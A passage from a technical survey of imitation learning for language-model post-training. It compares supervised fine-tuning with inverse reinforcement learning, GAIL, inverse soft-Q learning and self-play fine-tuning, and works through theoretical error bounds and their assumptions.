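DIL fits some tasks better than it fits chat. An agent is a language model that works in turns, taking an action such as searching the web or picking up an object, reading the result, and acting again. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends DIL to such tasks. Its chosen examples are expert runs, which amount to demonstrations. Its rejected examples are failed attempts by the agent after SFT, so in this case the rejected text does come from the reference model.

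The sample still doesn't fairly represent the reference model's behaviour, because it leaves out the successful attempts. ALFWorld, one of the benchmarks, is a simulated household where the agent scores 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. After SFT, a Qwen2.5-7B agent averaged 83.6 out of 100 on unfamiliar tasks, so a reference model at that level succeeds in most of its attempts.

Zhao and colleagues add weights for individual turns, because a failed run may contain one fatal decision among many sound ones, and penalising all of them equally would teach the agent to avoid good moves. They give more weight to turns where the agent's confidence after SFT was low. The derivation assumes that the ideal policy takes each of the expert's actions with a probability close to one, which fits poorly with tasks that have several good ways to proceed.

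On the unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the average score rose from 83.6 after SFT to 86.6 with a DPO-based method, 88.8 with DIL and 90.1 with the full method. The full method scored 89.3 without the turn weights, so most of the gain over SFT came from contrasting expert runs with failures. DIL did not always beat the DPO-based method, which scored 75.0 to DIL's 73.6 on familiar kinds of household task.

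### What a common objective settles

Calling all of this imitation does bring some order. SFT, adversarial imitation, DIL and DPO with $\beta=1$ can all be written as ways of moving a model's distribution of responses towards a target distribution. The rewards that they use are also closely related. A discriminator's log-odds compare the target with the current model, while DIL's reward compares it with the frozen reference model, and

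$$\log\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_\theta}=\log\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

The last term, averaged over the model's own responses, is the KL penalty in RLHF. Adversarial imitation includes that penalty in a reward that shrinks to zero as the model succeeds, while RLHF keeps it separate from the reward. Researchers can therefore apply ideas from one method to another, as Xiao and colleagues did when they brought in estimators from statistics.

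The common objective does not determine which divergence a developer should use, since that depends on how limited the student and the data are. It does not determine the estimator either. Xiao and colleagues list this among their open questions, along with whether DIL would still work if the model generated new responses during training.

It also doesn't establish whose behaviour deserves imitating. A demonstration comes from someone the developer chose as a model of good behaviour, whereas a chosen response is only the better of two and may still be poor. Takahashi and colleagues define "true human preference" as the distribution of responses that annotators preferred, so their method is guaranteed to converge to a distribution that includes any poor responses that won. In the example above, a quarter of the chosen responses are bad answers that beat other bad answers. Exact imitation would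 preserve them, even though the mixed pairs show which kind of answer the annotator wanted.

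## The case that behaviour cloning is enough

Two theoretical results support behaviour cloning when a developer has good demonstrations and wants a model that does as well as the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that SFT's loss avoids compounding errors, where a cloned policy's small mistakes build on each other, if the student can represent the demonstrator. Compounding errors had been the usual objection to behaviour cloning in robotics for more than a decade, but the 2024 work showed that much of this worry came from a loose analysis. Swamy and colleagues then proved that, under similarly ideal conditions, learning a reward and optimising it gives the same policy as plain likelihood training. If both results carried over fully to real language models, inverse RL would add a lot of work without improving on behaviour cloning.

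### Errors that grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the worry its standard form. Suppose a cloned model errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each token when it reads the demonstrator's text. After its first error in use, it is continuing text unlike its training data, and the cautious assumption is that it earns no reward from then on. If each of $H$ tokens can earn one point, an error at the first token costs up to $H$ points, an error at the second costs up to $H-1$, and so on. The expected loss is at most

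$$\epsilon\,\big(H+(H-1)+\dots+1\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\epsilon H^2$$

With $\epsilon=0.001$, a response of 100 tokens loses at most about 5 of its 100 points, but a response of 1,000 tokens could lose about 500 of its 1,000.

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several episodes of interaction. In a later method called DAgger, the expert labels the situations that the learner itself reaches, and the loss grows only in proportion to $H$ if the expert can recover well from mistakes. This work did not prove that recorded demonstrations are too weak, because its lower bounds apply to particular algorithms and not to offline learning in general, as Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*.

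When the only reward is a score for the complete response, as is usual in alignment, an error lowers the reward by at most $R$, the largest possible total. An error can occur at any of $H$ tokens, so the bound becomes $RH\epsilon$. If training uses $n$ demonstrations to pick a policy from a finite set $\Pi$ that contains the demonstrator's policy, then learning theory gives a per-token error rate $\epsilon$ of about $\log|\Pi|/n$, ignoring constants. The logarithm measures how much evidence is needed to single out one policy.

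If $R=1$, $H=1{,}000$, $\log|\Pi|=50$ and $n=10{,}000$, the old bound is $1\times1{,}000\times50/10{,}000=5$. This bound is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1.

### Treating the whole response as one draw

For a demonstrator who always gives the same response to a given prompt, Foster and colleagues proved a bound without the factor $H$:

$$J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

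Here $J$ is a policy's average total reward and $\hat\pi$ is the policy that SFT selects. The same numbers now give 0.005.

The factor of 1,000 disappears because the same parameters make the prediction at every position, so all 10 million tokens in the dataset test them. The old analysis treats each position as a separate prediction problem with 10,000 examples, and so allows an error once in 200 tokens. A candidate policy that disagrees with the demonstrator once in 200,000 tokens would disagree about 50 times over the dataset, and the chance that it never disagrees is about $e^{-50}$. There are $e^{50}$ candidates, so it is very unlikely that any candidate with a much higher error rate fits the data perfectly. One error in 200,000 tokens comes to 0.005 errors per response. This number does not grow with response length, because longer responses give a model more chances to go wrong but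 also provide proportionally more data for ruling out bad candidates.

The general proof works with complete responses throughout. Since the log-probabilities of tokens add up, SFT selects the policy in $\Pi$ that makes the recorded responses most probable. The proof compares a candidate $\pi$ with the demonstrator by the squared Hellinger distance, averaged over prompts:

$$D^2(\pi,\pi^E)=\sum_y\Big(\sqrt{\pi(y\mid x)}-\sqrt{\pi^E(y\mid x)}\Big)^2=2-2\sum_y\sqrt{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi^E(y\mid x)}$$

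This is 0 for identical policies and 2 for policies that never write the same response. Now take the average of $\sqrt{\pi/\pi^E}$ over the demonstrator's responses. It equals $1-D^2/2$. Over $n$ independent demonstrations, the product of these square roots averages $(1-D^2/2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. A distant candidate therefore has very little chance of making the data as probable as the demonstrator does. Adding up that chance over all $|\Pi|$ candidates shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy SFT selects satisfies

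$$D^2(\hat\pi,\pi^E)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The last step uses the distance to bound the lost reward. Suppose the demonstrator always writes one particular response and the model writes it with probability $p$. The squared distance $D^2$ is then $2-2\sqrt p$. The model loses at most $R$ when it writes anything else, so its expected loss is at most $R(1-p)$. Since $1-p$ never exceeds $2-2\sqrt p$, the expected loss is at most $R\,D^2$. With the constants restored and $\delta=5\%$, the bound in the example is about 0.011.

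Foster and colleagues found that other common losses, such as squared error, depend less favourably on length than the logarithmic loss does. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

The new bound also depends on sharing parameters across positions. If a developer trained a separate network for each of the 1,000 positions, $\log|\Pi|$ would be 50,000 and the bound would return to 5. If the reward were one point per token, $R$ would equal $H$, so the loss would still grow with length, but linearly rather than quadratically.

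Using 50 for $\log|\Pi|$ also makes the bound much smaller than it would be for a real model. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, suggest reading such logarithms as parameter counts, at 32 bits per parameter. A model with a billion parameters then has a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 22 billion, and 10,000 demonstrations give a bound of 2.2 million. The formula is unsuitable for predicting how well a real model will do, because neural networks learn from far fewer examples than this kind of counting suggests, as Swamy and colleagues also note. The theorem is useful because its form removes one reason for thinking that SFT must do badly on long responses.

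### Demonstrators who vary their answers

People rarely answer the same question twice in the same words. When a demonstrator's responses vary, Foster and colleagues' general bound still has no factor of $H$, but it has a term that shrinks more slowly with $n$, $R\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, which is about 0.07 in the example. The slower rate comes from sampling error, as in polling. If a demonstrator picks a good answer some fraction of the time, a learner who estimates that fraction from $n$ responses will be off by roughly $1/\sqrt n$.

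Harmless variation does not cost this much. Joshi and colleagues use Foster and colleagues' technique to show that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and up to logarithmic factors, the loss is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\,\log|\Pi|}{n}}+\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $\Delta$ is the demonstrator's own shortfall from the best possible answers. A demonstrator who phrases correct answers in a thousand ways has $\Delta=0$, and the fast rate returns. If the demonstrator is wrong 10% of the time on questions that all have a correct answer, the example gives about 0.027.

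In the worst case, a learner gains almost nothing by going back to the demonstrator with questions, according to a lower bound that Foster and colleagues proved for online imitation. If a kind of prompt turns up once in every $n$ on average, a learner who sees $n$ prompts has about a 37% chance of never meeting it. Questions about other prompts will not reveal what the demonstrator would write for this one, so the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess loses up to $R$ on a fraction $1/n$ of prompts. Inverse RL, which has only the recorded demonstrations, has the same problem.

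A worst-case result doesn't rule out that a particular task has structure that makes interaction useful. Zhang and colleagues looked for gains from interaction on arithmetic and mathematics tasks with realizable demonstrators, and found that SFT already matched the demonstrator.

The theorem's standard for success is also strict. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recalls a companion result that, for any two policies, some reward function makes the difference in reward about as large as their Hellinger distance permits. A learner who knows nothing about the reward therefore has to copy the demonstrator's whole distribution to be safe, though knowing something about the reward may make this unnecessary.

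### When a learned reward leads back to the same policy

Foster and colleagues' theorem is about how well SFT performs, while Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorems address whether learning a reward first, then optimising a policy against it, would give a different result.

The argument starts with a class of rewards that contains $r_\pi(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)$ for every policy $\pi$ the model can represent, and nothing else. Reward models and policies then have the same expressive power. If a bonus for varied output replaces the KL penalty, which amounts to using a uniform reference policy, the best policy for a reward $r$ is $e^{r}$, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. For $r_\pi$, this is $\pi$ itself, and no rescaling is needed.

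Fitting a reward from this class to the data by maximum likelihood is the same problem as fitting a policy, so the fitted reward is $\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that direct maximum likelihood would have chosen. The RL stage then searches for the policy closest to $\hat\pi$ in reverse KL, which is $\hat\pi$ itself because it is among the policies being searched.

Suppose three of four demonstrations for a prompt give answer A and one gives answer B, and the model writes only these two answers. SFT trains the model to write A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. Inverse RL infers that A's reward exceeds B's by $\ln 3$, and then finds that the best policy writes A three times as often as B, which gives the same probabilities. A weaker bonus for variety would exaggerate the preference for A, as a small $\beta$ does in DPO.

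Swamy and colleagues state the theorem for preference pairs, where the two routes are RLHF and a version of DPO without a reference policy. They remark that a similar argument works for SFT. Their second theorem includes the reference policy and shows that RLHF and ordinary DPO produce the same policy if the model can represent the best policy for the DPO loss. Both theorems hold even when the dataset is small or covers the possible responses poorly, so with ten misleading examples, both routes produce the same bad policy.

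Another of their results concerns self-play fine-tuning, which trains a model to favour the demonstrations over its own responses. This looks like it should add something to SFT, because the model's own responses show where it currently differs from the demonstrator. In the version with a linear link, the loss is simply the log-probability ratio $u_\theta$ of the model's response minus that of the demonstration. If the responses come from the current model, the gradient is the SFT gradient plus the average gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ under $\pi_\theta$ itself. That extra term is

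$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

$$=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Lowering the probability of the model's own responses has no effect on average, because any probability one response loses must go to the others. The same fact turned one form of DIL into SFT. The result requires no assumption about what the model can represent, but it does require the linear link. A curved link, such as the logistic function, gives some comparisons more weight than others, so the effects no longer cancel. In any real batch, the extra term is random noise around zero, so the linear version is SFT with noisier updates.

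### A reward cannot contain more than its data

Swamy and colleagues also offer an argument that does not depend on particular reward classes. A reward model learns about the demonstrator only through the dataset, and the policy learns only through the reward model. Information about the demonstrator passes along a chain:

$$\text{demonstrator}\;\to\;\text{demonstrations}\;\to\;\text{reward}\;\to\;\text{policy}$$

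The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that no step in such a chain can add information about its source. Fresh responses from the model add no information about the demonstrator either, because the reward model labels them, and all of its information about the demonstrator came from the demonstrations. In principle, sampling is unnecessary, since someone with unlimited computing power could calculate the best policy from the reward without generating any responses.

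This is a good reply to the claim that on-policy sampling creates new knowledge of what the demonstrator wanted. It is a much weaker argument for SFT, because SFT is also a step in a chain and also loses information. The inequality does not rank two procedures that start from the same data, and it does not account for the computation they need. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a Sudoku puzzle whose printed numbers already determine the solution. Filling in a few more squares adds no information, but it makes the puzzle easier to solve. A learned reward could help in the same way, or by steering training towards policies that generalise better.

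They looked for such loopholes because training with a reward model beat offline DPO in their experiments on preference data, although the theory predicted that the two methods would perform equally well.

### What would have to fail

For inverse RL to beat SFT on the same demonstrations, at least one assumption behind these results has to fail. Realizability is the most obvious candidate, since developers often train a small student on a much larger model's responses. Rohatgi and colleagues show that SFT's error can then depend on the response length $H$ again. If the best available student is at a squared Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the demonstrator, SFT can select one at about $\varepsilon^2H$. With 1,000-token responses, SFT could select a student at 0.5 even if the best one is nearly perfect, at 0.0005.

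Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every objective that sums token losses has this weakness, including those used in online imitation. A more elaborate estimator, which solves a min-max problem over pairs of policies, can use the same demonstrations to get within a constant factor of the best student. This estimator is impractical, however, and under a standard cryptographic assumption no efficient algorithm can remove the dependence on length altogether, even for a simple class of linear models. Adversarial imitation also solves a min-max problem, but that alone does not give it the same guarantee.

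Equal expressive power fails when what makes an answer right is easier to describe than how a demonstrator chooses among right answers. Joshi and colleagues study this case. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct write-ups, and a student who only wants full marks needs to produce one of them. Suppose that of two possible marking schemes, the true one accepts eleven answers and the false one accepts ten, and the demonstrator always gives the only answer that both accept. If the student can only spread its probability evenly over the answers that one scheme accepts, maximum likelihood picks the false scheme, because that gives the demonstrator's answer a probability of 1/10 instead of 1/11. The student is then right 10% of the time, however many demonstrations it sees.

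Their alternative learner assigns a weight to every scheme and gives the answer accepted by schemes with the most total weight. After each demonstration, it discards the schemes that reject the demonstrator's answer and doubles the weight of those that accept the demonstrator's answer but reject the learner's. The total weight never rises, because the schemes accepting the learner's answer had at least as much weight as those accepting the demonstrator's. The learner is never told which of its answers were wrong, but the true scheme's weight doubles with every mistake. Since that weight cannot exceed the total, a learner that starts with 1,024 equally weighted schemes can make at most 10 mistakes.

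The marking-scheme example is unfair to SFT in one respect, because a more flexible student would learn to give the shared answer. But the general point holds, and Swamy and colleagues make a related one. They show that when a developer restricts the reward model to simple rewards, RLHF performs maximum likelihood over only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, provided the policy class can represent them. This narrows the search, which may help if the true reward is simple.

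The assumption of exact optimisation certainly fails. Zeng and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee an exact minimum of the SFT loss for a neural network. The proof above tolerates an imperfect fit, but with a looser bound. If the model's average loss on the recorded responses exceeds the demonstrator's own by some amount, the bound on $D^2$ rises by up to that amount. The loss here is for the whole response, so an excess of 0.001 per token becomes 1 over 1,000 tokens, which is enough to make the bound useless when $R=1$. Imperfect optimisation can therefore make the bound depend on response length again, even when the student is large enough. This does not automatically favour inverse RL, which has to fit a reward and then optimise a policy, and can do both imperfectly.

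Finally, the developer may have information from outside the demonstrations, such as a verifier, preference pairs or further access to the demonstrator. Sriraman and colleagues show how valuable that access can be when the recorded text is slightly corrupted. In their model, noise replaces the demonstrator's choice at each token with probability $\eta$, and the student has to match the clean demonstrator. The number of demonstrations required grows like $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$, where $H$ is the response length in tokens. For 1,000 tokens, that is a factor of 2.7 if $\eta$ is 0.001 and about 24,000 if it is 0.01. No offline method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case, even given the rate and type of noise. A student that can query the same noisy demonstrator about its own partial responses needs a number of rounds that grows only with the square of the length. Inverse RL does not query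 the demonstrator, so without another source of information the number of demonstrations it needs in the worst case grows exponentially, as it does for SFT.

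## The case that inverse reinforcement learning gets more from the same demonstrations

The theorems that favour behaviour cloning assume a capable student and exact training. Supporters of inverse RL expect a learned reward to help when those assumptions fail, because a developer can use it in ways that demonstrations alone do not allow.

A reward can score responses that the demonstrator never wrote. Suppose a model tends to end its answers with an invented reference. The demonstrations don't contain that habit, so SFT can reduce it only by making other endings more likely. A reward model can score the model's own answers, and training can then discourage the habit directly. A reward also applies to prompts that have no demonstration, and prompts are much easier to collect than good answers. Because the reward covers the complete response, training can account for how an early token affects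 everything that follows it. SFT only trains the model to match the demonstrator's token, even where a different one would have led to an equally good answer.

In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) ask why developers learn rewards from preference pairs but not from demonstrations, which also reflect what people prefer. Zeng, Viano and colleagues argue that a learned reward can guide a model toward the demonstrator's goal in situations that no demonstration covers. They also repeat the older argument that a cloned policy's errors grow with the square of the response length, but Foster and colleagues' bound shows that this argument fails when the model being trained can represent the demonstrator's policy.

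Swamy and colleagues pointed out that a learned reward adds no information about the demonstrator. Any gain must therefore come from how the reward generalises or how training proceeds. Five algorithms differ a good deal on both.

### Alternating between a reward and a policy

The most direct method maximises the inverse RL likelihood, which requires the policy to be optimal for some reward. An inner optimisation finds the best policy for a given reward, and an outer one adjusts the reward until that policy makes the demonstrations probable. Li and colleagues use this method, as do Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. It descends from maximum-entropy inverse RL, a robotics method that uses a bonus for varied behaviour instead of the KL penalty.

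Two-level problems usually require second derivatives, which cost too much to compute for a language model. The closed-form solution for the best policy avoids them. Its logarithm is $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+r_\phi/\beta-\log Z$, and the gradient of $\log Z$ is an average over the policy's own responses. The gradient of the likelihood is therefore

$$\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi^*_{r_\phi}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

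Each update raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the policy's current responses. In the earlier example, the demonstrator gives answer A 75% of the time and answer B 25%. A policy that starts by giving each answer half the time produces A too rarely, so A's reward rises and B's falls. With $\beta=1$ and a reference model that also splits evenly, the policy gives A 75% of the time once A's reward exceeds B's by $\ln 3$. The increases and decreases then cancel on average, and the rewards stop changing.

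In practice, training repeats three steps:

1. Generate a response to each prompt with the current policy.
2. Update the reward model so that the demonstrations score higher than those responses.
3. Train the policy to maximise the new reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the policy step on a summarisation task. PPO is an RL algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. It usually relies on a critic, an extra network that predicts how much reward a partial response will earn. On a dialogue task, they saved memory by instead using a version of DPO that generates new pairs during training.

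The exact gradient can widen the gap between the two rewards indefinitely while the sampled responses stay fixed. Zeng, Liu and colleagues therefore also changed the reward step. They minimise $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y'))$, the standard reward-model loss with the demonstration as the chosen response and the policy's own response as the rejected one. This keeps the reward under control but changes the outcome of training. An unrestricted reward that fully minimises this loss equals $\log(\pi^E/\pi_t)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $\pi_t$ is the policy that generated the rejected responses. A perfect discriminator provides the same log ratio.

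In the example, the first round still works: the reward gap is $\ln 3$, and the policy moves from 50% to 75%. In the next round, the policy's responses are indistinguishable from the demonstrations, so the best reward is flat. A policy that optimises a flat reward with a penalty for leaving the original reference model returns to 50%. If both steps took small updates instead, training would settle at about 63%, where the reward and the penalty balance.

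A developer can get round this by updating the reference along with the policy, so that a flat reward leaves the policy unchanged, or by stopping after one round. Li and colleagues found that one round was enough in their experiments with a small model. They trained the reward on the whole dataset and then trained the policy once. This is convenient, but it drops the alternation their theory describes, since the reward is never trained on responses from the improved policy.

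Li and colleagues use a small example to argue that inverse RL is less extreme than SFT. A reference model gives three responses a third of the probability each, and the only demonstration is the third response. SFT, run to its minimum, gives that response a probability of 1. Inverse RL with a reward between 0 and $R$ gives it

$$\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{2+e^{R/\beta}}$$

which is about 0.79 when $R/\beta=2$, and leaves about 0.11 for each of the others. This could be valuable when the reference model already knows a lot and the demonstrations are few. But it is the limit on the reward that protects the other responses. Without a limit, inverse RL would also push the probability to 1. A developer could get the same three probabilities from SFT by adding a forward-KL penalty, with a weight of about 0.47, that keeps the student close to the reference model.

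The theoretical guarantees are modest too. Li and colleagues prove that their algorithms approach a point where the gradient is zero, but acknowledge that they do not know what policy this point corresponds to. Zeng, Liu and colleagues prove that a finite set of demonstrations gives a good estimate of the inverse RL likelihood for any fixed reward. The same kind of bound holds for the SFT likelihood, so this result does not favour either method.

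Inverse reinforcement learning requires training a reward model as well as the policy. Li and colleagues estimate that, when the two models are the same size, training takes about as long as two runs of SFT plus the time to generate a response to every prompt. At its peak, it needs enough memory to train one model while running another. RLHF needs roughly the same time and memory, but also requires collecting comparisons.

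An explicit reward also makes it easy to combine different kinds of data. Zeng, Viano and colleagues' method, AIHF (alignment with integrated human feedback), trains a single reward on a weighted sum of the demonstration likelihood and the Bradley-Terry likelihood of preference pairs. Each kind of data can then correct what the reward has learned from the other. Setting the weight on demonstrations to zero gives ordinary RLHF.

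### Adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the best-known form of adversarial imitation, usually called GAIL. A discriminator $D$ and a policy compete over one objective:

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^E}\big[\log D(x,y)\big]+\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log(1-D(x,y))\big]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

Here $D(x,y)$ is the estimated probability that the demonstrator wrote the response, and $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is. In this notation the policy's reward is $-\log(1-D)$. According to the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021), each round generates new behaviour from the policy, takes a gradient step on the discriminator, and then takes an RL step on the policy. Ho and Ermon used an RL algorithm that limits the size of each policy update, and later work uses PPO for much the same reason.

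GAIL's policy succeeds when the discriminator can do no better than guess. $D$ is then 0.5 everywhere and every response earns the same reward, $\ln2$, so the discriminator is useful only while the policy still differs from the demonstrator. After a perfectly successful run, a developer would have no useful reward to apply to new prompts. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), GAIL does not fully count as inverse RL because it never recovers the demonstrator's reward function. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) adds that the demonstrations may not even be optimal for the reward that the discriminator produces.

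GAIL is also hard to train. Suppose a demonstrator uses two equally good phrasings half the time each, and the policy currently uses the first one 60% of the time. A perfect discriminator gives the first phrasing a reward of 0.61 and the second a reward of 0.81. The policy step treats these rewards as fixed, so without an entropy bonus the best response is to use the second phrasing every time. The discriminator then learns to give the first phrasing a higher reward, and the policy swings back. Small steps and an entropy bonus dampen the swings, but both need careful tuning.

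Another failure occurs when the policy is still poor and the discriminator can easily distinguish its responses from the demonstrator's. If $D$ is 0.01 for one response and 0.001 for another, the odds that the demonstrator wrote them differ by a factor of ten, yet the rewards are 0.010 and 0.001, so the policy gets almost no guidance on which response is better. The log-odds reward, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, avoids this problem because it gives the two responses −4.6 and −6.9.

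Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, add that starting from a cloned policy helps less than one would expect, because the reward is inaccurate early on and can undo what cloning achieved. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, encountered these difficulties with language models. To stabilise GAIL on T5, an older family of Google models, they had to start from an SFT model and add loss terms, including the SFT loss. On Google's PaLM 2, they found GAIL very difficult to stabilise.

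GAIL updates also take longer than SFT updates. When Wulfmeier and colleagues trained the smallest of three T5 models, an SFT update took 189 milliseconds. A GAIL update took 451, plus 443 to generate the responses for it, nearly five times as long in all. On the largest model the ratio was about three. SFT used smaller batches, which slightly exaggerates the difference, but any method that generates text during training needs most of this extra time.

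### Inverse soft-Q learning

Wulfmeier and colleagues prefer a method that avoids both the discriminator and the sampling. It is a version of IQLearn, a robotics algorithm, rewritten as SFT with an extra term.

The extra term uses a part of the model's output that SFT ignores. At each position, a language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token. It exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all to get probabilities. Write $q_t$ for the logit of the demonstrator's token and $v_t$ for the logarithm of the sum, so that $\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=q_t-v_t$. Adding 5 to every logit raises $v_t$ by 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so SFT does not constrain $v_t$.

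Inverse soft-Q learning gives these numbers a meaning from RL. It treats $v_t$ as the value of the text so far, which is an estimate of the reward still to come, including a bonus for varied output. It treats $q_t$ as the value of continuing with a particular token. The reward that the model implicitly assigns to that token is then $q_t-\gamma v_{t+1}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Leaving out the discount weights on later positions, the loss is

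$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\sum_t\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\lambda\big(v_t+\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\gamma v_{t+1}\big)^2\Big]$$

The first part is the SFT loss. The expression inside the square is the implied reward, because $v_t$ and the log-probability add up to $q_t$. RL researchers call this expression a temporal-difference term, since it compares value estimates at successive steps. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives SFT, and a developer can raise $\lambda$ gradually.

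The derivation starts from the objective that the policy should reach each state and take each action as often as the demonstrator does. Checking this would normally require generating responses from the policy. But for the best policy under any given reward, the part that depends on the policy's own responses reduces to a telescoping sum of differences, $v_t-\gamma v_{t+1}$. With $\gamma=1$, if the values along a response are 7, 5, 2 and 0, the differences are 2, 3 and 2, which add up to 7, the value at the start. Any other response to the same prompt would also give 7, so the sum can be computed along the demonstration instead.

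The method connects each token to the text after it. Suppose the demonstrator's token has a logit of 5 and the value at the next position is 3. With $\gamma=1$ the implied reward is 2, and with $\lambda=0.1$ the term adds 0.4 to the loss. Training can reduce this term by lowering the logit or by raising the next value, which is tied in turn to the position after that. Unlike in SFT, the update for one token therefore depends on the model's outputs further along the response.

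It is less clear that this gives the model a better target. With one demonstration per prompt, a network that could output any value for each prefix could make the squared term zero without changing any probability. Working backwards from the end of the response, it would set $v_t=\gamma v_{t+1}-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$. Since text forms a tree, no other demonstration would require a different value for the same prefix. The term would then penalise no policy, not even one that had memorised every demonstration, so the best policy would be the one that SFT finds.

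Any benefit must therefore arise because a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt and position, so it can't set the values freely. A regulariser could plausibly help this way, and Wulfmeier and colleagues report less overfitting than with SFT. But the form of the loss does not explain why the effect should be good, so the case for the method is mostly experimental.

The offline version adds little computation because it needs no second network and no generated text. An update took 4% longer than SFT on the smallest T5 model (196 milliseconds) and about 31% longer on the largest. An online version also mixes in some of the model's own responses. Wulfmeier and colleagues, like Swamy and colleagues, expect little benefit from online data in single-turn text because the model can't take back what it has written. But Wulfmeier's team found that online data did make the implied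 rewards more informative, presumably because training then includes examples of text that should score badly.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, uses the model's own responses but needs neither a reward model nor an RL algorithm. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a game between two versions of the same model. The old version writes responses to the prompts in the demonstration set, and the new version learns to distinguish these responses from the demonstrations.

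The new version needs some way to express its judgement. Chen and colleagues use the change of variables from DPO, so that the judgement is the log ratio of the new version's probability to the old version's. The loss in round $t$ is

$$-\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D,\;y'\sim\pi_t}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

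This is the DPO loss with the demonstration $y$ as the chosen response, the old model's response $y'$ as the rejected one, and the old model as the reference. After each round, the new model replaces the old one and generates new rejected responses.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration admits to having no current data and suggests buses. The model's own response states that 55% of commuters drive. SFT would make the cautious answer more likely, while SPIN also makes the invented statistic less likely.

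Chen and colleagues rejected a linear loss because it has no lower limit. Swamy and colleagues' result gives another reason to reject it, since with a linear loss and fresh samples the method is SFT with extra noise. With the logistic loss, a pair that the model doesn't yet separate gets a weight of 0.5, and one that it separates by a margin of 4 gets 0.02, so training concentrates on the hard pairs.

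Chen and colleagues prove that the method reaches its optimum only when the model matches the demonstrator. That rules out stopping anywhere else, but it does not guarantee that training gets there. An unrestricted model that fully minimises the loss in one round becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^E(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the earlier example, a model that starts at 50% reaches the demonstrator's 75% in one round if $\beta=1$, and stays there. If $\beta=0.5$, it overshoots to 90%, returns to 50%, and repeats this cycle indefinitely. A smaller $\beta$ makes the swings larger. Developers stop training well short of the exact minimum, which helps, but the method's success then depends partly on the number of training steps. Zeng, Liu and colleagues saw their SPIN model get much worse at dialogue in its second round, although overshooting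 is only one possible explanation.

SPIN also assumes that every demonstration is better than the model's own response. This is reasonable when the model is weak and the demonstrator is an expert. As the model improves, more of its responses will be at least as good as the demonstrations, but SPIN will still train against them. SPIN also can't use prompts that have no demonstration, because each training pair needs one. It offers only the first of the benefits that supporters claim for a reward, which is learning from responses the demonstrator never wrote.

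Li and colleagues derived almost the same algorithm as SPIN from the two-level inverse RL problem, by replacing the reward with the policy's log ratio. Their version lets the developer choose how often to generate new responses, and generating them only once, at the start, reproduces the first round of SPIN. They estimate that it takes as long as one run of SFT plus the time to generate responses, with the same peak memory as SFT.

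### Self-Rewarding PPO

All the methods so far learn a reward while they train the policy, or instead of training one separately. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, start with SFT and then read a reward off the result. A response's reward is the log ratio of its probabilities under the fine-tuned model and the base model that fine-tuning started from:

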